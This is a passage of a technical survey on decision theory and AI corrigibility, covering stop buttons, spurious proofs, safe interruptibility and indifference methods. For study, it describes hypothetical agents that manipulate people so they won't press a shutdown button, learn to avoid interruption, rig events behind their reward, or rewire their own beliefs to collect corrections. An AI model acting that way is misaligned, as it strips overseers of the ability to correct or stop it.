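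Interventions do not stop the agent from making bad bets, because it treats the button's position as unrelated to whether anyone wants to press it. Suppose q is close to 1 and someone offers the agent 2 units of UN if the button stays up, in return for 1 unit now. The agent accepts even if it is certain that the programmers are about to press the button. According to Arbital, researchers suspected that such an agent might assign the actual world a probability at or near zero.

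The other problem the post describes is that people who press the button and find that it does not work would try to stop the AI some other way, such as with bombs. The agent plans for exactly this situation, so it benefits from ensuring beforehand that they won't resist, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. The post dismisses the idea of telling people not to resist as brittle and unrealistic.

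Later designs kept the do-operator. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* gives an AI two subagents, one planning under do(unpressed) and the other under do(pressed). *Stop button* intervenes on the person's wish to press the button instead of on the button itself. When the agent considers the case without a press, it imagines that the person has changed their mind, not that they press a disabled button and then look for another way to stop it. The causal model therefore has to include what makes a person want to press the button and what they would do otherwise.

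## Valuing actions that will not be taken, from 2010

The 2015 correction term conditions on whether someone presses a button. An agent that uses Jeffrey's version of expected utility also conditions on its own actions. It ranks each action a by E[U given a], which is undefined if the agent is sure it will not take that action.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, link this problem to agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can know its own program, and standard probability theory gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows. If the agent also knows its situation, it already knows what it will do, and every other action has probability zero. They study this case because it shows that nobody can yet define what would happen if an agent acted differently, even in a choice between two piles of money, not because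 they expect real machines to get stuck this way.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev described a version without probabilities in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The world is a program that runs the agent's program and returns a utility. The agent can read both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent takes action a, the utility is u", and takes the action with the highest u it has found.

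In formal logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes action 2, the statement "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is u" is true for every u. This is the logical counterpart of 0/0, which has no definite value because every x satisfies 0 · x = 0.

Slepnev argued that the agent would still choose well in simple worlds, because acting on its best theorem makes that theorem's premise true. But a commenter on the post gave an example of an agent that chooses badly on true beliefs. Action 1 yields 1000 and any other action yields 5. The agent is 99% confident that action 1 would yield 1 and that action 2 would yield 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Its belief about action 2 is therefore true. Its belief about action 1, read as an "if" statement, is also true because the agent does not take action 1.

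### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take $5 or $10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, although one would expect it to find none.

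The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can express statements about what it can prove. According to Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that provability implies truth only for statements it can prove anyway.

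Let P be "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true too.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can work this out from the two programs, so it can prove it.
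6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent gets no sign of this failure, because the proof is valid, P is true, and the agent never observes what taking the 10 would have yielded. Further thought does not help either, since the agent has made no logical mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call such an argument a spurious proof.

The result depends on details of the program. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first, and doesn't favour either action, takes the 10, because the honest proofs are very short. But Slepnev showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that a spurious proof can be shorter than an honest one. If the world program does a long computation before paying the 10, an honest proof has to follow that computation, while a spurious proof can skip it by relying on the agent not taking the 10. If the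 long computation ends in a payment of 0, the agent may make the right choice because of a spurious proof, and a test that checks only its choices would miss the fault.

A little uncertainty does not solve the problem. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often make the same argument within that 95%.

### Taking any action it can prove it will not take

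Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule to block spurious proofs, and Slepnev published it with a proof in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Before comparing actions, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take a particular action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev's agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement has a proof.

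In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the formal system proves that the agent gets 0 if it takes the 10. The system can also easily prove from the world's program that the agent gets 10 if it takes the 10. Both statements can be true only if the agent does not take the 10, so the system proves that it doesn't. But the rule then makes the agent take the 10, so the system has proved something false. A system that proves only true statements therefore cannot contain the spurious proof. The agent finds the real payoffs and takes the 10 without applying the rule.

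Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether a simple agent could do without such a rule. The agent goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first payoff it can prove. If it can prove that it will not take an action, it can prove every payoff for that action, so it records whichever comes first. If the list for taking the 10 starts with 0, the agent may record 0 and take the 5.

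If every list starts with the highest possible payoff, the agent would assign that payoff to any action it could prove it will not take. Benson-Tilsen shows that this ordering has the same effect as Nesov's rule, and that no other ordering guarantees the agent will take the best available action whatever the real payoffs are.

Benson-Tilsen still calls the rule unappealing, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. In a probabilistic version, the agent takes any action that has probability zero, but this might raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

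*two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that an accurate predictor brings the contradiction back. Someone with scans of the agent's brain and details of how the predictor works might be able to prove that the predictor will predict the 5, without first proving what the agent will choose. If they then imagine the agent taking the 10, the predictor must also predict the 10, which contradicts what they proved.

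### Exploring at random

A learning agent can avoid zero probabilities by sometimes choosing at random. If it does so with probability ε and has n actions, each action has a probability of at least ε/n. This is a real tremble, and it also gives the agent experience of every action.

Rare actions are still hard to evaluate. *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by a small probability p multiplies any error in the estimate by 1/p. Suppose the agent takes an action with probability 0.001. If its estimate of the probability that it both takes the action and succeeds is off by 0.0002, then its estimate of the chance of success given the action is off by 0.2.

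Exploration also has to be unpredictable to the agent. If the agent knew it was not about to explore, it could treat ordinary rounds as a separate case in which it has never tried the action. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

Even when every action has a positive probability, the values may be unreasonable. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage would have many other bad effects. Suppose the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent and the left path 5, while a damaged agent that goes right gets −100. The value of going right is then −100, even if the chance of damage is one in a trillion, because dividing by the probability of going right cancels that chance. The agent stays on the left because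 going right would be evidence of damage.

Exploration corrects this value if it is much more common than damage. If the agent goes right with probability 0.001 to explore and with probability one in a billion because of damage, the value of going right is just under 10. If exploration is as rare as damage, the value is −45. As with trembles in game theory, the result depends on the ratio of the two small probabilities.

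An explored action can also have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee or punish a single random theft, so the agent could learn through exploration that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

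### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem, devised by Sam Eisenstat, in which the repairs cause the failure. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the probabilistic version, the agent crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and stays if it gives staying probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero.

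Let X be "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". Suppose the agent can prove X. It then values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so it would never cross to maximize expected utility. If it does cross, it must be because crossing had probability zero, so the troll blows up the bridge and X is true. The agent can therefore prove that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem it can prove X, so it stays.

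If the agent's logic is consistent, it would never cross for the dumb reason, and the bridge would be safe. The agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent, so some doubt about the bridge would be reasonable. Instead, it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001.

Random exploration does not defeat the argument. Demski treats it as the last in a series of similar rules: an agent can take an action when it proves that it won't take it, when the action has probability zero, when its probability is below ε, or at random with probability ε. If the agent explores, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever it crosses at random. An agent that can prove that crossing is bad will cross only for a reason that the troll punishes, so the same proof works. An agent that also learns which mathematical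 statements to believe may cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

A learner that doesn't reason about proofs can also fail, because every crossing it tries as an experiment ends in an explosion. Demski doesn't regard this failure as a reasoning error, since it is sensible to avoid something that has gone badly every time. If the learner starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses routinely and keeps being rewarded.

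One commenter found the logical agent's reasoning sane, too. The commenter argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is good, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. The reply was an analogy to chess, where a player has to work out what follows from a move without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise, good moves will look mad just because the player avoids them.

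The reply seems right about what an agent needs, but it does not give a method for calculating it. Demski accepts that such cases are probably rare, and describes a catch-22 in which agents need Nesov's rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule makes Troll Bridge possible. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that agents should not calculate the consequences of an action from conditional probabilities. The consequences and the conditional probabilities would agree in real situations but could differ in hypothetical ones such as crossing the bridge. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that works this way.

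### Updating without dividing

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy discussed two problems it addresses: the true environment may not be among those the agent can consider, and the environment may simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. The theory builds on an older idea, which Kosoy describes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and takes the action whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest.

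Ordinary conditioning fits badly with this rule. Suppose an agent has two distributions and is choosing a plan for the case where an event B occurs. The first distribution gives B a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.1. If B does not occur, the agent gets 1. If B occurs, a bold plan yields 0.6 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, while a cautious plan yields 0.4 under both.

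| Plan | First distribution | Second distribution | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, before B | 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.64 | 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Cautious, before B | 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.46 | 0.1 · 0.4 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Bold, after ordinary conditioning | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious, after ordinary conditioning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before observing B, the agent prefers the bold plan. If it then observes B and divides each distribution by the probability that distribution gave to B, it switches to the cautious plan. The division discards the information that B was unlikely under the second distribution, and that the agent would have done well under that distribution if B had not occurred.

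After observing B, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps each distribution's weight on B, 0.9 or 0.1, without scaling it up to 1. It then adds a constant for what it would have received outside B, which is 0.1 under the first distribution and 0.9 under the second. The sums are the same as before the observation, so the agent keeps to its plan. The full theory then rescales everything by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

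A distribution that gave B probability zero causes no error. It now has weight 0 and a constant of 1, so it gives every plan a value of 1. If all the distributions gave B probability zero, all plans tie and the agent is indifferent between them, like Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's agent.

For environments that predict the agent, the theory uses a device called Nirvana, an outcome with infinite reward. Each hypothesis includes a particular policy for the agent, and under that hypothesis, departing from the policy leads to Nirvana. Because the agent considers only the lowest value across hypotheses, it ignores any hypothesis that its own policy contradicts.

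Newcomb's problem shows how this works. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box, which always holds $1,000. Whichever choice the agent makes, the hypothesis that it makes the other one leads to Nirvana. The worst case is then the remaining hypothesis, which gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the worst case for taking one box would be an empty box, and the agent would take both.

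Nirvana and Nesov's rule work in similar ways. Benson-Tilsen's agent starts by assigning every action the highest possible payoff, so that no proof can rule an action out. The infra-Bayesian agent gives the highest possible reward to contradictions, and its worst-case rule then discards them.

But a contradiction that has probability zero can still cause trouble. Suppose the large box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. Under the hypothesis that the agent would take both boxes, the predictor leaves the large box empty. An agent that would take only the full box never contradicts this hypothesis, because it never sees a full box. The hypothesis therefore limits it to $1,000, the same as an agent that would take both. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the contradiction has a positive probability,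 so the expected reward under the hypothesis is infinite and the hypothesis no longer limits the agent. Kosoy and Appel also have a version that gives such contradictions an infinitesimal probability.

Working agents of this kind are recent and small. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents one for Newcomb-like problems and one-step choices with finitely many outcomes. As motivation, it cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that ordinary learners, which estimate a value for each action, cannot settle on a policy if switching would earn more once the environment has responded to it. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is such a policy, because taking both pays $1,000 more once the money is in place.

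### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

The same problem arises when someone else evaluates the actions. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each action available to a decision maker. The decision maker looks at the forecasts, picks an action, and cancels the bets on the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how this rewards dishonesty. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only A's forecast. The expert does better by pushing B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

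Forecasters usually receive payments under a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives them the highest expected score only if they report what they believe. One example is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Chen and colleagues have the decision maker choose at random, giving each action a a positive probability d(a), and divide the score by that probability. If s(a) is the expected score of the forecast for action a under the ordinary rule, the expert expects

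Σ d(a) · s(a)/d(a) = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision. The total equals what a separate market for each action would pay if the decision maker could take every action and observe every result, so the expert does best by making each forecast honestly.

Chen and colleagues also prove that strict incentives for honesty require full support, meaning that every action has a positive probability of being taken. If an action has probability zero, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any given report. No scoring rule can therefore give both experts a higher expected score for reporting honestly than for submitting the other's forecast.

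Dividing the score by the action's probability keeps the average payment correct but makes individual payments vary widely. Suppose a forecast would earn a score of 1 and the action has probability d. The expert receives 1/d with probability d and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. The average of the squared payment is d · (1/d)², or 1/d, so the variance is 1/d − 1. At d = 0.001, the payment is 1,000 and the variance is 999. The standard deviation is about 32 times the average, and the action has a 37% chance of never being chosen in 1,000 decisions. As d shrinks, the average stays at 1 and the variance grows without bound, but at d = 0 the expert never receives a payment for this forecast.

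The decision maker's worst-case loss also grows without bound as d shrinks, so Chen and colleagues work out how small d can be on a given budget. If the largest payment is 10 before it is divided by the action's probability, and the budget is 10,000, the action needs a probability of at least 0.001. Any probability left over after every action has its minimum can go to the action the decision maker prefers.

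*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters need not know each action's exact probability, as long as they trust that it is positive. That trust may be hard to earn, since Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who promises to hire the worse developer occasionally is "simply not credible".

Random decisions are not always necessary, however. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a scheme in which a lender always lends to the borrowers who seem most likely to repay. The participants' own uncertainty when they make their reports gives them a reason to be honest.

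### Paying for a recommendation, or making forecasters compete

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, avoids forecasts for untaken actions. An expert recommends one action and predicts its outcome, and the decision-maker, called the principal, always follows the recommendation. Ordinary scoring rules work badly here because they give higher scores for predictable actions. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, an honest prediction earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

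Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project that pay in proportion to the principal's utility, so that the expert wants the best action. If the shares are sold at a range of prices, an expert who thinks each is worth $6 buys all those that cost less, which reveals the expected utility. This method doesn't require dividing by a probability. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, when the principal follows the advice, no rule can strictly reward honesty about anything else, such as the chance of a particular outcome, without undermining the expert's incentive to recommend the best action.

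In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) objects that the principal's utility function is often hard to specify. The scheme can also fail if the outcome changes what the principal wants or prevents honest reporting of it. Hudson is mainly concerned with advice from AI systems, and instead has two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the others' average.

Suppose the principal wants a certain outcome, which has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. If a single predictor with a logarithmic score is honest, the principal takes action 1 and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. The predictor can raise this to −0.56 by claiming that action 1 has only a 20% chance, which steers the principal to action 2, whose result is easier to predict. With two predictors, steering gives neither an advantage because it raises both scores equally. The principal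 uses the more favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor gives the false 20% and the other the true 50%, the principal takes action 1, and the dishonest predictor's expected score is about 0.22 lower than its rival's.

Hudson proves that if all the predictors have the same information, the principal takes the best action in every equilibrium without having to choose at random. Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial task with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on ordinary scores learned to steer the principal towards predictable actions, and their forecasts became less accurate for all eight actions. The principal's utility levelled off with these networks but kept rising with competing predictors.

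The competition does not score forecasts for untaken actions, so predictors have only a weak incentive to be honest about them. A predictor cannot exaggerate too far, because a rival could gain by getting the principal to take that action. The principal can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random, but only among actions that would be acceptable if the truth were known. Chen and colleagues' scheme requires a positive probability even for disastrous actions, and Hudson adds that AI predictors would need more training data as those probabilities shrink. Hudson's scheme allows a disastrous action to have probability zero. The principal can then rely on the predictors to identify it as unacceptable, but not to forecast its effects accurately.

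## Safe interruption and events the agent cannot influence, 2016 to 2018

A learning agent has to try an action to find out how much reward it brings, and a person with a stop button can keep it from trying. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied this problem for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximize reward. In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. The average reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

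Orseau and Armstrong override the agent's behaviour and leave its rewards unchanged. During an interruption, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as stepping back from a cliff, as if it had decided to do so itself. A function I determines when an interruption should start, for example when an operator sends a signal. The agent then obeys with probability θ and otherwise carries on. This θ is a setting inside the agent, not an estimate of how often people press the button. At θ = 0.9, the agent ignores one signal in ten, but it makes a new random choice at every step, so an operator who keeps signalling for three steps fails to interrupt it only once in 1,000 attempts.

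The button has to fail occasionally so that the agent can explore. If people always stopped the agent at the cliff, it would never take its own actions there, and its average reward for each of them would be 0/0. The learning theorems require the agent to take every action in every situation infinitely often, so θ must be low enough to allow that. People also want the button to work, so Orseau and Armstrong require θ to approach 1 over time.

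### What a guarantee in the limit allows

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms for estimating the value of each action in each situation. After every step, both move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus a discounted value for the next action. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent goes on to do. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so an interruption that changes this action also changes what Sarsa learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for the original task despite the interruptions, provided θ rises slowly enough.

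They also give a case in which Sarsa fails. The agent can collect 0.9 and stay where it is, or collect 1 and move to a second place. There it can collect 1 again, but people may interrupt it and force an action worth 0. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. Without interruptions, always collecting 1 is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. If at least half the interruptions succeed, this falls below 1.75, while staying put is worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. More experience doesn't help, because staying put is the better policy for an agent that expects interruptions. Safe Sarsa fixes this by updating the estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

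The proof for Q-learning allows a schedule in which, on its nth visit to a situation, the agent explores with probability c/√n and ignores a signal with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are any positive numbers up to 1. If people always signal in a situation where the agent has four actions, an action that neither the agent's estimates nor the interruption policy favours has probability cc′/(4n) on the nth visit. The sum over all visits is cc′/4 times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound, so the agent tries the action as often as the theorem requires.

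It may take a very long time. With c and c′ both equal to 1, the agent is expected to try the action 3.6 times in the first million visits. If the designers set c′ to 0.01 to make the button more reliable, the expected number falls to 0.036, so the agent has most likely never tried the action. The theorem covers every positive c′, but not c′ = 0, where the button always works. Another permitted schedule depends only on time: the agent ignores a signal at step t with probability c′/log t. With c′ = 1, it still ignores 7% of signals after a million steps and 5% after a billion.

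The definition of safety also concerns only the limit. A policy is safely interruptible if, for some sequence of θ approaching 1, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. This permits any behaviour during a finite period. The theorem for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so that no early mistake is permanent. A robot that could permanently destroy its stop button while still learning would not meet this assumption.

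For environments where mistakes can be permanent, Orseau and Armstrong compare the learner with an optimal agent that starts from the same situation, so the comparison leaves out any damage the learner has already done. They prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that no computer could run. Its average shortfall goes to zero in every environment that a deterministic program can generate, but serious mistakes can still continue forever if they become rare enough. With its original exploration rate, the agent would have had to ignore interruption signals with probability 1/log(log t), which is still 38% after a million steps, so they made it explore more.

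They left open whether θ can grow faster and how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour at 2am every night, which the agent ought to prepare for. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives each of several agents its own interruption scheme and notes that interruptions may change the joint policy the agents learn.

### The wristband robot

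Safe interruptibility stops interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. Sometimes people also want the reward to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to cause it. Armstrong and O'Rourke collected methods for this in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). They call an event riggable if the agent's policy can change its probability, and unriggable if it cannot.

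Their example is a robot at a concert where only adults may drink. Half the people who arrive are adults, and each person's appearance matches their true age group with probability 2/3. The robot can give a person a wristband, refuse one, or check their ID. It loses 1 for each ID check. Human staff then spot-check 1% of people. If they find that the robot made the wrong decision about a wristband, they correct it and the robot loses 1. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

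Suppose the robot honestly gives wristbands to the people who look like adults. It is wrong about a third of them, and staff catch 1% of its mistakes, so its expected penalty is 1/300. Half the people end up with wristbands and buy a drink. The expected reward per person is

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.497.

If the robot gives everyone a wristband, it is wrong about half of them, and staff catch one person in 200. That person costs the robot 1 and buys nothing, while the other 199 each bring in 1. The expected reward is

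199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband and sells drinks to minors. Having a wristband is a riggable event, and the robot's reward depends on it.

### Two ways to replace the wristband

The policy counterfactual makes the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. If the robot's default is to check everyone's ID, adults would have wristbands and minors would not. Serving a drink then earns 1 if the person is an adult and loses 1 if not, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to each. Handing out more wristbands doesn't change anyone's age, so the robot gains nothing by it. When a person looks like an adult and still has the wristband at the bar, the robot assigns a probability of 200/299, or about 67%, to their being an adult, and serves them.

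The drawback is that people can no longer control the robot through the real event. If a supervisor took away a drunk adult's wristband, this robot would keep serving that person, because its behavior depends only on who would have had a wristband under the default policy.

With the causal counterfactual, the robot does respond to the real wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke use two unriggable events, a spot check that finds an adult and a spot check that finds a minor. Serving a drink earns 1 in the first case, loses 1 in the second, and earns nothing if there was no spot check. After a spot check, adults always have a wristband and minors never do. So if someone has a wristband, only the case of a checked adult affects the robot's decision, and it serves them. If they have none, only the case of a checked minor matters, and it refuses.

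In general, the method replaces an event X and its opposite with two unriggable events. Each can happen only if the event it replaces will happen whatever the agent does, and each must be statistically independent of the reward it multiplies. The probabilities of the two events serve as weights on the rewards, and the definition requires at least one of them to be nonzero after every history.

The robot meets the last condition only because it can't tell whether a spot check took place unless it receives a penalty. For someone who looks like an adult and has a wristband, the weight on "checked adult" is 1/100 · 200/299, or 2/299, and the weight on "checked minor" is zero. Suppose the robot has a camera and sees that staff did not check this person. Both weights are then zero, so serving the drink is worth 0 · 1 − 0 · 1 = 0, and refusing it is also worth 0. For 99% of the people the robot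 meets, all its choices at the bar tie, and the wristband no longer makes any difference. If "serve" comes first on its list of actions, it may serve every minor who asks. The failure is silent because zero is an ordinary value and no calculation breaks down.

If the robot knew before handing out wristbands that there would be no spot check, it would have no reason to hand them out correctly either, because its penalties come only from spot checks. Even without the camera, the incentive is weak. The expected penalty for serving someone who looks young and has no wristband is 2/299, or about 0.007, so a tip worth 0.01 would outweigh it.

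### Disbelief as a division or a multiplication

Sometimes designers want an agent to act as if an unriggable event Z could never happen, while its beliefs stay accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief and show two ways to write it. Let p be the probability that Z does not happen, and R the ordinary reward. An agent that really rules out Z calculates the conditional expectation

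E[R given not Z] = E[R, counted only when Z does not happen] / p.

Alternatively, the agent keeps its beliefs and receives a constant c whenever Z happens. Its expected reward is then

c · (1 − p) + p · E[R given not Z].

They compare this to betting on a coin. Someone who is certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will someone who receives a fixed amount whenever the coin lands heads, because the bet matters to both only if the coin lands tails. Z is unriggable, so p is the same for every policy, and the two formulas rank policies identically whenever p is positive. But at p = 0, the division gives 0/0, while the multiplication gives c for every policy, so the agent is indifferent between all of them.

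The multiplication never produces an undefined value, but in software different policies can get the same score before p reaches zero. For example, if c is 1 and p is 10⁻²⁰, the second formula rounds to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic for any ordinary reward. Setting c to zero avoids this.

Both versions fail if the agent can influence Z. The version that divides allows the lottery trick that defeated the 2015 correction term. The version that multiplies gives the agent a reason to cause Z if c is more than it expects to earn otherwise.

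The wristband robot behaves honestly if it disbelieves that staff will skip a spot check, because it then acts as if they check everyone. But like Armstrong's agent with the blocked wire, it also takes bad bets, such as one that wins 1 if staff check the next person and loses 1,000 if they don't.

### Corrective rewards, and who calculates them

Armstrong and O'Rourke's last method changes an agent's reward from R to R′ at a set time, without the agent preparing for the change or resisting it. Just after the change, the agent receives the corrective reward

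C = (the most it could still have expected under R) − (what it now expects under R′).

The expected gain from R′ cancels, so until the change the agent acts exactly like an R-maximiser. Unlike the 2015 correction term, this one starts from the agent's actual history at the moment of the change, so it does not divide by the probability of a press.

For the robot, R is the reward for assigning wristbands and R′ is the reward for serving drinks. Each wristband brings in 1 at the bar and a correction of −1, which cancel, so only the penalties for wrong wristbands remain. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate the top row of the table below, and the other rows follow from the same probabilities.

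| Method | Honest wristbands | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| Policy counterfactual | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Causal counterfactual | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Effective disbelief, as a division | 0.167 | 0 |
| Corrective reward | −0.0033 | −0.0050 |

All four methods make honesty the better policy, but in three of them the margin is less than 0.004 per person. A very small bonus for each wristband would reverse the ranking.

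A weakness of corrective rewards is that the agent has no incentive to keep C in its program, because it would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of R′, which would make C more stable.

The correction also covers only changes to the agent's own reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, imagines two self-driving cars training for a race on a track with patches of ice. If a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it for the interruption. The second car has a 40% chance of winning, and wins for certain if it forces the first car onto the ice. The first car has no incentive to resist, because it receives a correction of 0.6, so nothing stops the second from raising its expected reward from 0.4 to 1. Armstrong's repair corrects every car for every change, which subtracts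 0.6 from the second car's reward and removes its gain. But each car then has to calculate what the others would do under rewards they no longer have, and a commenter pointed out that an agent joining later could upset the balance.

Another problem is that the agent calculates the correction with its own probabilities, which it may be able to change. In *example of double indifference*, an agent values heads at 1 and tails at 0, and people are about to reverse these values. The agent believes the coin is fair, so the correction is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If it first rewires itself to be certain of heads, the correction will be 1 − 0 = 1. It currently expects 0.5 from the toss either way, so it expects to gain 1 by rewiring itself. It may do this even if it would then turn down a profitable bet on tails.

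Double indifference adds a second correction whenever the agent changes how it estimates probabilities. The second correction replaces the corrections the agent expects from the new estimator with those its current estimator would give. In the coin example, it removes 1 and adds 0. The agent can still adopt a more accurate estimator to make better decisions.

But the second correction also gives the agent an incentive to adopt a bad estimator early on, just to collect the correction for switching back. Each second correction therefore has to subtract all the later ones. *Double indifference is better indifference* does not determine in general when these sums converge. According to *double corrigibility better corrigibility*, the method removes only the advantages that the agent can foresee with its current estimator.

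### A lottery in which people choose the utility

Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, returned to the lottery objection. In his example, an AI does not yet know whether people will tell it to maximise utility u or utility v, each with probability 0.5. It also holds a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise the chosen utility to 1. If it loses, u is 0 and v is 0.5. Left alone, the AI expects 0.1 if people choose u and 0.55 if they choose v, for an average of 0.325.

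The AI could instead arrange for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins, which makes the expected value of u, given that people choose it, equal to 1. A correction that raises v to the same level gives the AI an expected utility of 1. Adjusting the utility so that each choice still seems to have probability 0.5 gives 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. The AI manipulates people's choice in both cases.

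Stratified indifference sorts the possible cases by what people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action. It scores each case by that utility, even if people choose the other one after the AI's interference:

P(u by default) · E[u in those cases] + P(v by default) · E[v in those cases].

The manipulation still yields 0.1 if people would have chosen u, but only 0.5 if they would have chosen v, because after a win the AI now spends the money on u. The average is 0.3, less than the 0.325 the AI gets from leaving people alone. The AI still values genuine improvements, so an action that made u worth 1 and v worth 0.5, whichever people chose, would score 0.75.

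A commenter noticed a problem with applying the formula to the shutdown button. If the default action is to do nothing, people would almost never shut the AI down, so the shutdown utility has a weight close to zero. If the weight is exactly zero, the formula multiplies zero by an undefined expectation, and a program that calculates that expectation as a ratio gets NaN. A program that skips the term gives the AI no incentive to shut down well.

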